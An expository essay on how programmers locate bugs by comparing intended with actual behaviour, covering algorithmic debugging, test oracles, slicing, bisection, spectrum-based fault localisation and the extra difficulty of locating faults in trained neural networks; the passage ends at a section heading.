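# Locating bugs by comparing intended and actual behaviour, in conventional software and in deep learning

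## What a bug is in a program, and what a trained network is

Debugging is finding and removing errors in programs. A programmer notices that a program did not behave as its makers intended, then traces the difference back through the run to the instruction where it began. This requires someone who can say, at least roughly, what the program should have done.

A growing share of software is made with deep learning. Engineers write a program that adjusts the numbers inside a neural network until the network performs a task well, but nobody writes the instructions by which the trained network recognises a face or completes a sentence. When the network gives a wrong answer, engineers may not know what to compare its inner workings with, or whether it contains any instruction to find. How far they can still locate bugs by comparing intended and actual behaviour depends on what counts as a bug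 and what training produces.

### Defect, infection and failure

Ko's textbook chapter *Debugging* points out that people use "bug" for the incorrect code, for the misbehaviour when that code runs, and for the real-world trouble that follows. Software engineers have narrower terms. A *defect* is an error in the code, which is also the strict meaning of "bug". An *infection* is an error in the program's state, the values its variables hold at some moment of a run. A *failure* is an error that someone can see from outside, usually a wrong output. According to O'Reilly's *How Failures Come to Be*, the opening chapter of the textbook *Why Programs Fail*, the programmer creates a defect, the defect infects the state when the code runs, and the infection later becomes visible as a failure. Some writers, including Ko, say "fault" instead of "infection".

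The Debugging Book's *Introduction to Debugging* gives the example of a function that removes HTML markup, the tags in angle brackets that format a web page, and returns the plain text. The function reads its input one character at a time and keeps two yes-or-no variables: `tag`, which is on while the current character is inside a tag, and `quote`, which is on inside a quotation within a tag. The programmer meant `quote` to switch at any single or double quotation mark inside a tag, but wrote the condition as `c == '"' or c == "'" and tag`. In Python, "and" binds more tightly than "or", so the defect is that the condition holds for a double quotation mark anywhere, and requires only a single one to be inside a tag.

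For the input `"<b>foo</b>"`, the function should return `"foo"`, including the quotation marks. At the first character, a double quotation mark outside any tag, the function wrongly switches `quote` on, and the state is infected. The next character, `<`, should switch `tag` on, but the code ignores the start of a tag while `quote` is on. So `tag` wrongly stays off too, and the function copies the markup into the output. The failure is the returned value, `<b>foo</b>`, which still has the tags but is missing the quotation marks.

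The same function handles `<b>foo</b>` correctly, so a defect does not always lead to a failure. An infection does not always lead to one either. Ko imagines a program that should count from 1 to 10 but has two defects. One starts the counter at 0, and the other skips printing the first value. The counter is wrong at the start, but the program still prints 1 to 10.

Working backwards, however, every failure traces to some infection and every infection to some defect, according to lecture slides from Saarland University. Debugging is therefore a search for a defect that exists. This assumes working hardware and correct input; The Debugging Book notes that when the input was wrong, the place to look is whatever produced it. Because a person wrote the code, the book also traces each defect to a mistake, a human act or decision that produced the error.

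All these terms refer to errors, or departures from what is right, which is a narrower category than causes. Whether something is an error also depends on something outside the code. Ko gives the example of a web application with security holes that let an attacker send commands to the database. The holes are defects in a shop's website, but the identical code is correct in an application that teaches students to recognise such holes, because there they are intentional.

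### The levels from intention to execution

A series of decisions about what the code is for comes before the code and lies outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* arranges these decisions in levels, following a scheme by the logician Giuseppe Primiero, and illustrates the upper levels with a phone app that filters out calls from call centres.

The top level is the *intention*, which is what users want, in this case for the annoying calls to stop. The *specification* turns this into requirements. The app must keep a blacklist of call-centre numbers, update it every so many days, check each incoming number against it, refuse the call if the number is listed and let it through otherwise. An *algorithm* is a procedure that meets those requirements, for instance a particular way of searching the list. Programmers express the algorithm in *source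 code*, in a language such as Java or Python, and a compiler translates it into *machine code*. The last level is *execution*, in which the physical processor carries out the operations.

Each level sets the standard for the levels below it, and a bug is a mismatch between two levels. If the specification requires an update every 30 days and the code performs one every 300, a programmer who compares the two will find the error. But suppose the code does exactly what the specification requires, and the calls keep coming because call centres change their numbers every morning. The mismatch is then between the specification and the intention, and comparing the code with the specification will not reveal it. In 1950, Alan Turing made a related distinction between errors of functioning, where the machine does not carry out its instructions properly, and errors of conclusion, where it carries them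 out properly but still does not do the job.

Each level is checked differently. A mathematical proof can show that code agrees with a formal specification, but only tests can show that a physical machine behaves as the code requires. Checking a specification against an intention would require access to the minds of the people who asked for the software.

Identifying a bug requires knowing what the system was intended to do, because its actual behaviour cannot be the standard for judging that same behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory that leaves intentions out and defines a thing's function as whatever its physical capacities bring about. On this theory, pumping blood is the heart's function because the heart can contract. If a call filter began to block the user's own friends, blocking friends would likewise become a new function of the app, and there would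 be no standard by which to call it a fault.

### Specifications and models

Not every description of a system can supply the standard either. The philosopher of computer science Raymond Turner separates two roles that a description can play. Something is a specification, in his phrase, when it has "correctness jurisdiction over an artefact": if the specification and the system disagree, the system is what must change. A *model* describes the system, and if the two disagree the model must change. (Machine-learning engineers also call a trained network a "model", which is an unrelated use of the word.)

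Turner (2020), in *Computational Intention*, shows that one and the same description can play both parts. His example is the greatest common divisor. A number z is the greatest common divisor of x and y if z divides both and no larger number does. With a | b for "a divides b", the definition comes to this:

Gcd(x, y, z) ⇔ z | x and z | y, and no w > z has both w | x and w | y

Turner pairs this definition with a short program that uses Euclid's method. The program divides x by y, replaces x with y and y with the remainder, and repeats until the remainder is zero. It then returns the last number it divided by. For 48 and 18, the remainders are 12, 6 and 0, and the program returns 6. The program agrees with the definition if Gcd(x, y, z) is true whenever the program returns z for the inputs x and y.

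The definition of the greatest common divisor is only mathematics until someone uses it to specify or describe a program. If a developer adopts it as a program's specification and the program returns 3 for 48 and 18 instead of 6, the program is wrong and the developer repairs it. Someone else might find the program on a scrap of paper, written in a programming language they do not know, run it on a series of inputs, and conjecture that it computes the greatest common divisor. The definition is then a theory of the program, which is the role of a model. If the program returns 3 for 48 and 18, the conjecture is wrong, so the finder gives it up and leaves the program unchanged.

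The formula, the test and the result are the same in both stories, but what gets revised is different. Neither the formula's wording nor its accuracy determines which thing is revised. So a description can fit a system perfectly and still be useless for showing that the system has an error, because any mismatch is treated as an error in the description.

The same description can serve first as a theory and later as a specification. Turner observes that before any code exists, developers interview their clients and form a theory of what they want, revising it until it fits. Once everyone agrees on the theory, it becomes the standard for the software. He borrows Wittgenstein's image of an empirical statement that hardens into a rule. Developers also rewrite specifications that prove too expensive or physically impossible, or that turn out to misstate what the clients wanted, and Turner accepts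 that his clean division is an idealisation. Even so, for each comparison between a description and the thing it describes, someone must have decided which one to change if they disagree.

Running the Euclid program also tests the compiler, the operating system and the hardware, and a wrong answer could come from any of them. Programmers normally assume that these are correct and look for the error in their own code.

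### Test oracles

A test requires a verdict on whether a particular output is correct, but the specification may exist only on paper or in somebody's head. Whatever supplies the verdict is called a *test oracle*. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) surveys research on how to obtain one. The oracle problem is the difficulty of distinguishing a system's correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input.

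Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a partial function from tests to true or false, meaning that it gives a verdict for some tests and none for others. They compare it with the "ground truth", an imaginary oracle that is always right and is unattainable in all but trivial cases. An oracle is *sound* if everything it accepts is correct, and *complete* if it accepts everything that is correct. Practical oracles cannot in general be both. Their survey sorts 694 publications, from 1978 (when the term first appeared) to 2012, by the source of the verdict.

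The largest group, 317 publications, deals with written rules. A rule may be a full formal specification or an *assertion*, a condition inside the code that stops the program if it is false. Complete rules take a lot of work to write. The Debugging Book notes that an assertion that checks the final output of its markup function would be as complex as the function itself. A partial rule can take very little work, and one line requiring that `quote` never be on while `tag` is off would have caught the defect.

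Another 245 publications derive the oracle from some other source, such as a reference program. A second team writes its own version, testers run both on the same input, and a disagreement shows that at least one version is wrong. Elaine Weyuker, one of the originators of this idea, was thinking of programs that people write to find an answer nobody yet knows. An earlier release of the program can also be the reference. Testers can instead check a relation that must hold between several runs. For example, they can test a program that computes powers of e without knowing the value of e to the power 0.3, because the results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1.

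Some derived oracles come from the program under test. Daikon runs a program on many inputs and collects conditions that held in every run, and testers then check later versions against those conditions. In Turner's terms, Daikon produces a model, which the testers then treat as a specification. This is risky because the conditions can include an existing defect as if it were intended behaviour. People are supposed to remove such conditions by hand, but Barr and colleagues cite a study of Java programs in which people misjudged half of the incorrect conditions that Daikon had inferred.

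There are also general signs of a bug, which 76 publications cover. A crash, or an attempt to write outside the memory set aside for some data, is nearly always an error. Checking for these signs requires no knowledge of what the program is for, so it misses wrong answers that the program gives without crashing.

The remaining 56 publications address what to do when no automatic oracle exists and a person has to judge the output. According to the survey, this is usual in industry, where most testers have neither formal specifications nor automated oracles and must check outputs themselves. Human judges draw on unwritten expectations and knowledge of the field. They are slow and expensive, but they can recognise errors no one thought to write a rule against.

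Most of these oracles check outputs. Intermediate values are harder to check. The Debugging Book notes that programs usually have some specification of their inputs and outputs, but not necessarily of their intermediate results.

### What a neural network computes

Suppose the makers of the call filter replace the blacklist with a neural network that uses a number's calling pattern to estimate whether a call is a nuisance. Its input is a short list of figures, such as how many calls the number has placed in the past hour, their average length, and how often the recipient hung up immediately.

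The network is a large arithmetic formula, arranged in *layers*. Each layer consists of units, and each unit multiplies every one of its inputs by some number, adds up the products and a constant, and puts the sum through a simple fixed function. A common choice is to replace negative sums with zero:

a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The multipliers w and the constant b are the *weights*, and the result a is an *activation*. Each layer's activations are the inputs to the next layer, and the last layer produces the output, here the probability that the call is a nuisance. People choose the *architecture*, meaning the number of layers and units and how they connect, but not the weights.

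After training, a network's weights stay the same for every call, but it computes new activations each time. An activation is therefore the counterpart of a variable's value during a run. The closest counterpart to a weight in ordinary code is a constant, but weights come without the name and reason that a constant has in a well-kept program (such as "maximum calls per hour"). Large networks have many billions of weights.

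*Training* sets the weights, which start as random numbers. A *training program*, which people write in the ordinary way, feeds the network examples with recorded right answers (*labels*) and computes a *loss*, a number that measures how far the network's outputs are from the labels. If a call was a nuisance and the network gave that answer a probability of p, a common loss is −ln p. The loss is about 0.11 when p is 0.9 and about 2.3 when p is 0.1.

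The training program next works out, for each weight, how steeply the loss would rise or fall if that weight increased slightly. This slope is the *gradient*. *Gradient descent* moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

Here L is the loss and η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a slope of 2, a weight of 0.50 becomes 0.48. The training program updates all the weights together, on one small batch of examples after another, often for many thousands of rounds. Then the engineers freeze the weights, and the result is a *trained network*.

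No one assigns a function to any particular weight during this procedure. The loss also usually depends only on the outputs, so any activations in the middle layers are acceptable if they lead to good outputs.

### Transformers

Most large language models use an architecture called the *transformer*, which processes text as *tokens* (words or pieces of words). For each token, the network looks up a list of numbers in a table of learned weights. Each layer takes these lists as input and adds its results to them. Researchers call the running total at each position in the text the *residual stream*.

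A layer has two kinds of parts, *attention heads* and a *feed-forward* block (also called an MLP). Attention heads carry information from one position to another. For each position, a head computes how much weight to give to that position and each earlier one, then adds in a weighted mixture of information from those positions. In "The keys to the cabinet", a head at the last word might give most of its weight to "keys", which would help the network continue with "are" rather than "is". The feed-forward block treats each position separately, with units much like those in the call filter.

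After the last layer, the network computes an output score, or *logit*, for every token in its vocabulary, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

If there were only two candidates, with scores of 3 and 1, their probabilities would be about 0.88 and 0.12. Ordinary code uses these probabilities to pick a token, appends it to the text and runs the network again. In the main phase of training, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that came next in the training text. Developers then train the network further on examples of good answers and on ratings of its own answers, and some publish specifications of how it should behave.

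The people who run a transformer can read every weight and activation exactly, overwrite any of them, and run the network again. In that respect, a transformer is as open to inspection as any program in a debugger.

### Four places for a fault

If the new call filter blocks a call from the user's doctor, four things in the system could be at fault.

One is the training program. A line of it might pair each call with the label from the next row of the table, so that the network learned from the wrong labels. This is a defect in the full sense, because a person made a mistake, the code doesn't match the algorithm it was meant to implement, and an engineer can correct the line and train again.

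The data and the training objective can be wrong even when every line of code is right. Patients may have reported their surgery's recorded appointment reminders as nuisance calls, and those reports became labels in the data. Or the loss may penalise blocking a doctor's call no more than letting a call centre through, although users mind the first far more. The mismatch is then between what the makers wanted and the data and objective they gave the training program.

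The learned weights can be at fault even when the code does what its programmers intended, the labels are accurate and the loss is reasonable. In this example, the trained network gives a high score to any number that rings many different people early in the morning. This rule worked well on the training examples but goes wrong for surgeries. Errors in the code or the data also affect the weights, but those effects disappear when someone corrects the errors and trains the network again. Here there is no such error to correct, and no line of the code contains the rule about early mornings.

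Finally, the code that serves the network to its users can also be wrong. Even if the weights are good, the app on the phone may report call lengths in minutes when the training data had them in seconds, so the network receives inputs unlike any it was trained on. This is again an ordinary defect, although from outside it looks like a fault in the network.

In each case, all the user sees is that a call that should have come through did not. The app does not crash or show an error message, so the failure does not show which of the four to examine.

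## How a bug is located by comparing intended and actual values

A wrong output shows that a program has a fault, but not where it is. To find it, a programmer compares values inside the run with the values they should have had. If a step received correct values and produced a wrong one, the error arose in that step. If the step received a wrong value, a wrong output doesn't show that the step is faulty, because correct code can also produce a wrong output from a wrong input.

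In 1982 Ehud Shapiro turned this reasoning into a procedure called *algorithmic debugging*. He designed it for logic programs, which consist of facts and rules. *A Survey of Algorithmic Debugging* (Caballero, Riesco and Silva, 2017) describes how other researchers adapted it to many other kinds of programming language. A small invented program can show how it works.

### A worked example

A shop gives 10% off orders of 80 or more and 5% off all others. This program computes what a customer pays:

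```
def line_total(quantity, price):
    return quantity * price

def subtotal(order):
    s = 0
    for quantity, price in order:
        s = s + line_total(quantity, price)
    return s

def rate(s):
    if s > 80:
        return 0.10
    return 0.05

def discount(s):
    return s * rate(s)

def total(order):
    s = subtotal(order)
    return s - discount(s)
```

A customer orders three items at 10 and two at 25. The line totals are 30 and 50, so the subtotal is 80. The discount should be 8 and the price 72, but the program charges 76.

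An algorithmic debugger runs the order again and records every function call, with its arguments, its result and the further calls it made. The record forms a tree with `total` at the root. `total` called `subtotal` and `discount`, `subtotal` called `line_total` twice, and `discount` called `rate`. The debugger then displays one call at a time, and the programmer says whether its result is the intended one.

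| Call | Result | Intended result | As intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| `total(order)` | 76 | 72 | No |
| `subtotal(order)` | 80 | 80 | Yes, so skip the two calls it made |
| `discount(80)` | 4 | 8 | No |
| `rate(80)` | 0.05 | 0.10 | No, and it called nothing |

The wrong price could have come from either of the functions that `total` called. The subtotal is right, so the discount must be wrong. `discount` only multiplies the subtotal by the rate that `rate` returns, and `rate` returned the wrong value, 0.05, for an order of 80. Since `rate` called no other function, the defect must be in its own three lines. One of them tests `s > 80`, "more than 80", where the shop meant "80 or more".

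The programmer could have answered all four questions without seeing the code, because they only needed to know what each function should return for the arguments it received.

### Why the search ends at a defect

Caballero and colleagues call a node of the tree *buggy* if its result is wrong but the results of all the calls it made are right. Any tree with a wrong result at the root contains a buggy node. If every call the root made returned the right result, the root itself is buggy. Otherwise, at least one of those calls returned a wrong result, and the same test applies to that call. A finished run has a finite number of calls, so repeating the test must eventually reach a buggy node.

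Caballero and colleagues assume that the code behind a buggy node is wrong, an assumption that the designers of each debugger must justify for their own programming language. It is safe when a result depends only on the function's code, its arguments and the calls it makes. But suppose `rate` looked up its threshold in a shared settings table, and an unrelated function had overwritten the 80 with 100. Then `rate(80)` would return 0.05 without calling anything, and the search would end at `rate`, even though its code is correct. To avoid this, the debugger would have to treat the setting as an input to the call and show it to the programmer.

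Skipping the calls under a correct result can hide an error. If `line_total` had returned 40 and 40 instead of 30 and 50, the subtotal would still have been 80, and the programmer would have missed two wrong values. The search would still have found a buggy node, because Caballero and colleagues show that removing a correct call and everything beneath it leaves a tree that still contains one. Each session finds one defect, so the programmer corrects it, reruns the program and starts another session if the output is still wrong.

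Some calls have no right answer. If an error elsewhere made the program call `rate(-20)`, the programmer could not say what the result should be, because no order has a negative value. *Truth versus information in logic programming* (2013) describes a version of the method with a third verdict, *inadmissible*, for calls that should never have happened. An inadmissible call does not count as wrong, so the search attributes the bug to the function that made the call.

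Which function has the defect also depends on how the programmer meant to divide the work. The shop's rule sets the price at 72 but does not determine which function should supply the missing 4. If the programmer had meant `rate` to return the basic 5% that everyone gets, and `discount` to add the rest for large orders, then `rate(80) = 0.05` would be right and the defect would be in `discount`, even with the same four results. Locating a bug therefore requires an intended result for each part as well as for the final output.

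### How many questions, and who can answer them

The number of questions depends on the order in which the debugger presents the calls. Insa and Silva (2011), in *Optimal Divide and Query (extended version)*, compared the known strategies on 28 programs whose trees had 5 to 4,619 calls. They treated each call in turn as the buggy one and counted the questions needed to reach it, without using human programmers. The questions covered an average of 51% of the calls when the debugger worked from the bottom of the tree upwards, and 21% when it worked from the top down, as in the shop example.

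Shapiro's own strategy, *divide and query*, took 14.6%. It selects the call whose subtree contains the most calls without exceeding half of those remaining, so that either answer eliminates a large part of the tree. In the shop's tree of six calls, it would start with `subtotal`, whose subtree contains three of them, and then go straight to `rate`. It would need two questions after the initial failure, while the top-down search took three.

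The saving is much greater in large trees. For the largest program, a recursive one with 4,619 calls, the percentages correspond to roughly 2,300 questions for bottom-up search, 21 for top-down search and 13 for divide and query. The number of questions also depends on the tree's shape. If one function directly makes hundreds of calls that make none of their own, each "yes" rules out only one of them. On another program, with 1,357 calls, divide and query needed about 74 questions.

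These counts assume that someone can answer every question correctly. *Scientific Debugging*, a later chapter of *Why Programs Fail*, gives reasons to doubt this for real programs. A large program makes millions of calls, many of which exchange data through shared structures too big for a person to check. A programmer debugging a compiler might have to answer "Are these 4 megabytes of executable code correct?" Programmers also dislike having a tool dictate the search. The method works best in languages where functions have few effects besides returning a result. Caballero and colleagues found in 2017 that it had still not moved from universities into industry.

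*Scientific Debugging* says that all of these problems would disappear if an automatic oracle answered the questions. The oracle would need a specification of the intermediate results, and the book assumes that no specification exists in a form a machine could use.

A recent alternative is to have a language model answer. *Procedural Refinement by LLM-driven Algorithmic Debugging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026) does this for a set of puzzles in which the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second. A candidate for the rule takes the form of a logic program, whose clauses have the form

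H ← B₁, …, Bₖ

meaning that H is true if B₁ to Bₖ all are. Let M be the set of facts that should be true under the correct rule. A clause is at fault in a particular run if every Bᵢ is in M but H is not. This is the buggy node again, in logical notation. In the shop program, "the discount on 80 is 4" follows from "the rate for 80 is 0.05". Neither belongs in M, so that step is not at fault, and the search moves on to the step that produced the rate.

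The language model judges whether the selected facts belong in M. The example pairs show what the final grids should look like, but a puzzle of this kind does not specify what the intermediate steps should produce, so the model has to infer that from the examples. In Turner's terms, it uses a theory of the rule as a specification, and if the theory is wrong, the search can wrongly identify a correct clause as the bug.

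### Slices and assertions

*Program slicing* narrows the search without requiring the programmer to judge every step. The programmer picks one wrong value, and a tool finds the slice, which is every line that could have affected that value, either by computing something that goes into it or by controlling which other lines run. In `rate`, the line `return 0.05` supplies the wrong rate, and `if s > 80` causes that line to run instead of `return 0.10`. The programmer can ignore all lines outside the slice.

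Mark Weiser, who introduced slicing around 1980, computed slices that cover every possible input. In the shop program, such a slice for the price contains all eleven lines inside the functions, so it does not narrow the search for the bug. If the program also calculated the parcel's weight and delivery date, the slice would exclude the code for those. A *dynamic slice* covers a single run. For the failing order, it excludes only `return 0.10`, which did not run.

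*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) states that Weiser's slices are too large to be useful in most realistic cases. Dynamic slices are smaller but often still fairly large, and programmers rarely use them. A slice also cannot contain a line that the programmer forgot to write, because it consists of existing lines.

Parnin and Orso also review the few experiments that tested slicing with human users. Weiser and a colleague found no benefit from a slicing tool on a program of 100 lines. They did find a benefit on a program of 25 lines, when they replaced the tool with a printout that combined slices from failing and passing tests. The best result came from Whyline, a tool that lets a user click on part of a program's display and choose a question such as "why is this rectangle blue?" The tool then highlights the lines responsible. In a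 study of 20 people investigating two real bugs in a program of 150,000 lines, those with Whyline finished twice as fast as those with an ordinary debugger. Whyline has no specification of the right colour, but the user chooses that question because the rectangle should not be blue.

Assertions also narrow the search. *Assertion checker for the C programming language* treats algorithmic debugging as a special case of debugging with assertions, in which the assertions are about the results of calls. Unlike an answer given during an algorithmic debugging session, a written assertion remains available for later searches.

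A failing assertion makes the failure visible closer to the defect. In The Debugging Book's markup function, asserting the one-line rule about `quote` and `tag` would have stopped the program at the first character. An assertion that holds rules out the earlier part of the run as the source of an error, but only for the property it checks. The shop's programmer might assert that a discount is never negative and never more than the subtotal, but the wrong discount of 4 satisfies both conditions. An assertion that the rate is 0.10 whenever `s >= 80` would catch the error, but it repeats the rule that `rate` is supposed to implement, so a programmer who had misunderstood the rule would probably write `s > 80` in both places.

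In the lecture slides *Fixing the Defect*, Zeller puts failing assertions first among the places to look for a bug, ahead of anomalies such as a function that runs only when the program fails. If an assertion is correct, its failure shows that a value is wrong, whereas an anomaly is a difference between runs that may be harmless.

### Binary search over a run and over versions

A programmer who can judge the program's whole state at any moment can search the run by halving it. They stop the program about halfway through and inspect the variables. If the values are correct, the error happens later, and if not, it has already happened. Twenty such checks are enough for a run of a million steps. The search ends with two consecutive moments, the first with a correct state and the second with a wrong one, and the defect is in the step between them.

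*Scientific Debugging* gives an example in which one check of this kind locates the bug. A program should sort the numbers a user types in, but for 11 and 14 it prints 0 and 11. The programmer suspects the sorting function and stops the program at the start of that function. The list should contain two numbers at this point, but it contains 11, 14 and 0, and its recorded length is 3. So the error happened earlier, in the code that calls the sorting function, which passes a length that is one too large. The programmer could find this only because they knew what the list and its length should have been at that point.

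Halving also works on a program's history, since programmers store successive versions of their code. If the order for 80 came to 72 in version 1 and 76 in version 1,000, a programmer can find the change responsible in about ten tests. Engineers at the computer maker Cray Research described this method, now known as *bisection*, in 1997, and the version-control system Git has a command for it. The programmer only needs to know whether each tested version's final output is correct, not what the intermediate values should be. *Delta debugging* extends the idea to other differences, such as those between two inputs. Researchers also compare successive versions of a trained model.

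Bisection requires little, but it locates a bug less precisely. It finds a change, which may include thousands of lines and may only have exposed an older defect. If the output switched between right and wrong several times, the search will find one of the switches, but not necessarily the relevant one. Bisection also requires a version that worked. If the programmer wrote `s > 80` on the first day, there is no such version. The same is true if the shop's rule was "more than 80" until last month. Every version now fails the test, although the code was correct until the rule changed.

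### Ranking lines by correlation

Another family of methods compares many runs of the same version. The programmer sorts test runs into passing and failing, and a tool records which lines each run executed. The idea, as *How Helpful Are Automated Debugging Tools?* explains it, is that code executed mostly by failing runs is more likely to be faulty than code executed mostly by passing ones. This is *spectrum-based fault localisation*, after the "spectrum" of lines that a run covers. The tool gives every line a score and lists the lines from most to least suspicious. A common choice is the Ochiai score:

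score = ef / √((ef + nf) × (ef + ep))

Here ef is the number of failing runs that executed the line, nf the number of failing runs that did not, and ep the number of passing runs that executed it. The score is the square root of the product of two fractions. The first, ef / (ef + nf), is the share of failing runs that executed the line, and the second, ef / (ef + ep), is the share of failures among the runs that executed it. A line scores 1 if every failing run and no passing run executed it, and 0 if no failing run did.

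Suppose the shop's programmer tests orders with subtotals of 20, 40, 80 and 100. The program charges the right price for every order except the one for 80.

| Line of `rate` | Subtotals that execute it | ef | nf | ep | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `if s > 80` | 20, 40, 80, 100 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0.50 |
| `return 0.10` | 100 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| `return 0.05` | 20, 40, 80 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.58 |

The line `return 0.05` gets the highest score, even though it is correct. The faulty comparison ties for second with eight other lines that also run for every order.

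Adding tests cannot make the faulty comparison score higher than the correct line, `return 0.05`. Only orders of exactly 80 fail, and all of them execute both lines, so the two lines always have the same ef and nf. Every passing run that executes `return 0.05` executes the comparison first, so the comparison's ep is never lower. The ranking still helps somewhat, because a programmer who opens the file at `return 0.05` will see the faulty comparison two lines above.

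Ties are also common in real programs. *Where Is the Bug and How Is It Fixed?* (Böhme, Soremekun and colleagues, 2017) gives Ochiai scores for a bug in `find`, a widely used program that searches for files. A user who asked for files less than two days old got those exactly two days old. The statement that programmers had identified as faulty was one of 26 that tied for the highest score, 0.98.

These methods need much less information about what was intended than algorithmic debugging does. *FDG* (2021), which presents a way of choosing further tests to narrow down the faulty code, notes that the user has to judge only the final output. Anyone who knows what the program should return for a given input can therefore use it. But without intended values for the individual lines, a tool cannot distinguish a faulty line from a correct one that runs alongside it.

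### Whether ranked lists help programmers

Researchers usually evaluated such tools by how high the faulty line appeared in the list. This assumes that a programmer reads the list from the top and recognises the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso tested that assumption on 34 graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. The students had 30 minutes for each of two bugs. One was in a version of Tetris with about 2,400 lines, where square blocks rose when the player tried to rotate them. The other was in NanoXML, a library of about 4,400 lines for reading XML files. The ranked list came from Tarantula, a scoring method that predates Ochiai, and the students could click an entry to open that line.

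In the main experiment, 24 students used the list for one bug and only ordinary tools for the other. On average, they took 12 minutes 42 seconds on Tetris with the list and 14 minutes 14 seconds without it, and 20 minutes 16 seconds on NanoXML with the list and 22 minutes 30 seconds without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. Among the ten students who solved both bugs, those with the list finished Tetris in an average of 8 minutes 51 seconds, against 14 minutes 28 seconds for the others, a statistically significant difference. Parnin and Orso formed this group after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than a planned comparison. A preliminary trial with other students had also found that the list helped on Tetris.

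The remaining ten students all used the list for both bugs, but Parnin and Orso had altered it for some of them, moving the faulty Tetris line down from position 7 to 35 and the faulty NanoXML line up from 83 to 16. Students with the altered list took longer on Tetris (12:36 against 10:12). They also took longer on NanoXML (18:30 against 15:12), even though the change should have helped them there. These differences were not significant either, but with so few students, only a large effect would have been significant.

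The position probably mattered so little because students did not read the list from top to bottom. In logs from the main experiment, more than a third of their moves skipped at least one entry, and those jumps passed over ten entries on average. Many students were looking for lines that fitted a suspicion they already had. Recognising the fault was also harder than researchers had assumed. Of the ten students who clicked on the faulty line, only one stopped using the list at that point, and the others continued for another ten minutes on average. Several students said they wanted the list to include the values of variables during the run.

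The study covered only two bugs, in code the students had never seen. NanoXML also printed an error message that gave everyone a starting point, which may explain why the list helped more on Tetris. Later researchers tried to involve the programmer more. In *Enlightened Debugging*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2018) proposed Enlighten, an interactive tool that starts with a statistical ranking and then uses the developer's feedback.

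The list may also have discouraged repairs that only hide the symptom. The Tetris fault was a wrong setting for the number of positions a square can take. Quite a few students without the list left the setting alone and changed the rotation code so that the symptom disappeared. None of those who used the list to fix the fault did this. Zeller calls such repairs "ignorant surgery". In one example from his slides, a program computes a wrong balance for account 123, and someone has added a line that increases that balance by 45.67, which corrects the output but leaves the defect in place.

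### Whether programmers agree on the place

A tool can find "the" location of a bug only if programmers agree on where it is. Böhme and colleagues tested whether they do with 11 professional software engineers and one researcher. The participants worked on 27 real bugs in `find` (17,000 lines) and the text-search program `grep` (19,000 lines). For each bug, they received a short report, the code and a failing test. They had to name the regions of code needed to explain the bug, describe how the failure happened and write a fix. On average, they took 32 minutes to diagnose a bug and another 16 to fix it.

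The participants worked separately and mostly agreed. For more than half of the bugs, over 75% of the participants named the same location. On average, 10 of the 12 gave essentially the same explanation, and those who gave a different one were less confident in it. Böhme and colleagues conclude that locating a bug is not a subjective matter. But their sample was small and self-selected. They invited 89 engineers, and most dropped out before the experiment or never began it.

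Agreeing on the explanation of a bug did not narrow it to a single line. A typical diagnosis covered about ten statements, and for most bugs these were in three or four separate regions, often in different functions or files. The bug in `find` shows why. To interpret "-2" as "less than two days", the program calls a function that reads the minus sign and moves a position marker past it. When the program later calls the function again, the marker is at the "2", so the function finds no sign and returns "exactly two days". The function works as written in both calls, and the error is in how the calls interact. The original developers fixed it by adding two lines that save and restore the marker, without changing any existing lines. Participants found other fixes, such as giving the first call a copy of the marker. For 18 of the 27 bugs, at least one participant wrote a correct repair that differed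 in concept from the developers'.

Many of the repairs were wrong, even though most participants had understood the bug. Of 290 corrections, 282 made the failing test pass, but only 182 passed the researchers' review. Most of the rejected corrections broke something that had worked before. Others fixed only part of the bug, or removed the symptom and left the cause. The participants could not have found these problems from the failing test alone, because a single test gives little information about what the program should do in other cases.

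Böhme and colleagues also asked participants whether a tool could ever explain each bug automatically. For five of the seven crashes, more than three quarters thought so. For a typical bug that produced wrong output without crashing, only about a third did. Those who doubted it mainly cited the difficulty of understanding code and the lack of a complete specification. They answered in 2015 and 2016, before language models could write working programs.

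## How experiments find causes when the specification runs out

Algorithmic debugging stops working when nobody can say what an intermediate result should have been. The computer scientist Andreas Zeller addressed this situation in *When Abstraction Fails* (2005), arguing that programmers cannot in general locate errors in a program's state but can locate causes by experimenting on the program.

### Why errors need a specification and causes do not

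Zeller starts from the premise that calling a value an error requires some specification of what it should have been. Programmers have only partial specifications for a program's state between input and output. A type declaration may require a variable to be a whole number, an assertion may check a condition at one point in the run, and tools can detect common mistakes such as writing past the end of a list. Many values can be wrong without breaking any of these rules.

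Without a way to tell whether a value is correct, a programmer cannot judge whether the code that produced it is correct. The programmer then cannot find when the state became infected, and so cannot locate the defect. A fuller specification would help, but one that covered every aspect of the state would be as complex as the program and as likely to contain errors.

Programmers can still locate defects because, according to Zeller, they decide what the code should have done while they examine and repair it. The defect is then whatever part of the original code differs from the repaired code. This fits Böhme and colleagues' finding that professionals mostly agree on how a bug arose, even without a complete specification. The argument therefore limits what a tool can do with a written specification, but it doesn't rule out diagnosis by people who understand the program.

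A failure cause is anything that, when altered, makes the failure disappear. To show that something is a cause, a programmer needs a test that detects the failure and two runs, one with the suspected cause and one without it. The programmer doesn't need to know what the altered value should have been.

If a cause is anything without which the failure would not have happened, almost everything is a cause, including the whole program and the electricity supply. Zeller's *Causes and Effects in Computer Programs* therefore borrows the idea of the closest possible world. The programmer compares the failing run with the most similar run that does not fail, and counts only a minimal difference between them as the actual cause. Programmers, unlike historians, can test for causes by repeating events as often as they like with one thing changed.

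The cause of a failure isn't always an error. If a computer catches a virus from an email, the virus code caused the infection, but it isn't an error in the email, because an email is allowed to contain anything. A program can also contain errors that have nothing to do with the failure being investigated.

### A program that sorts one number too many

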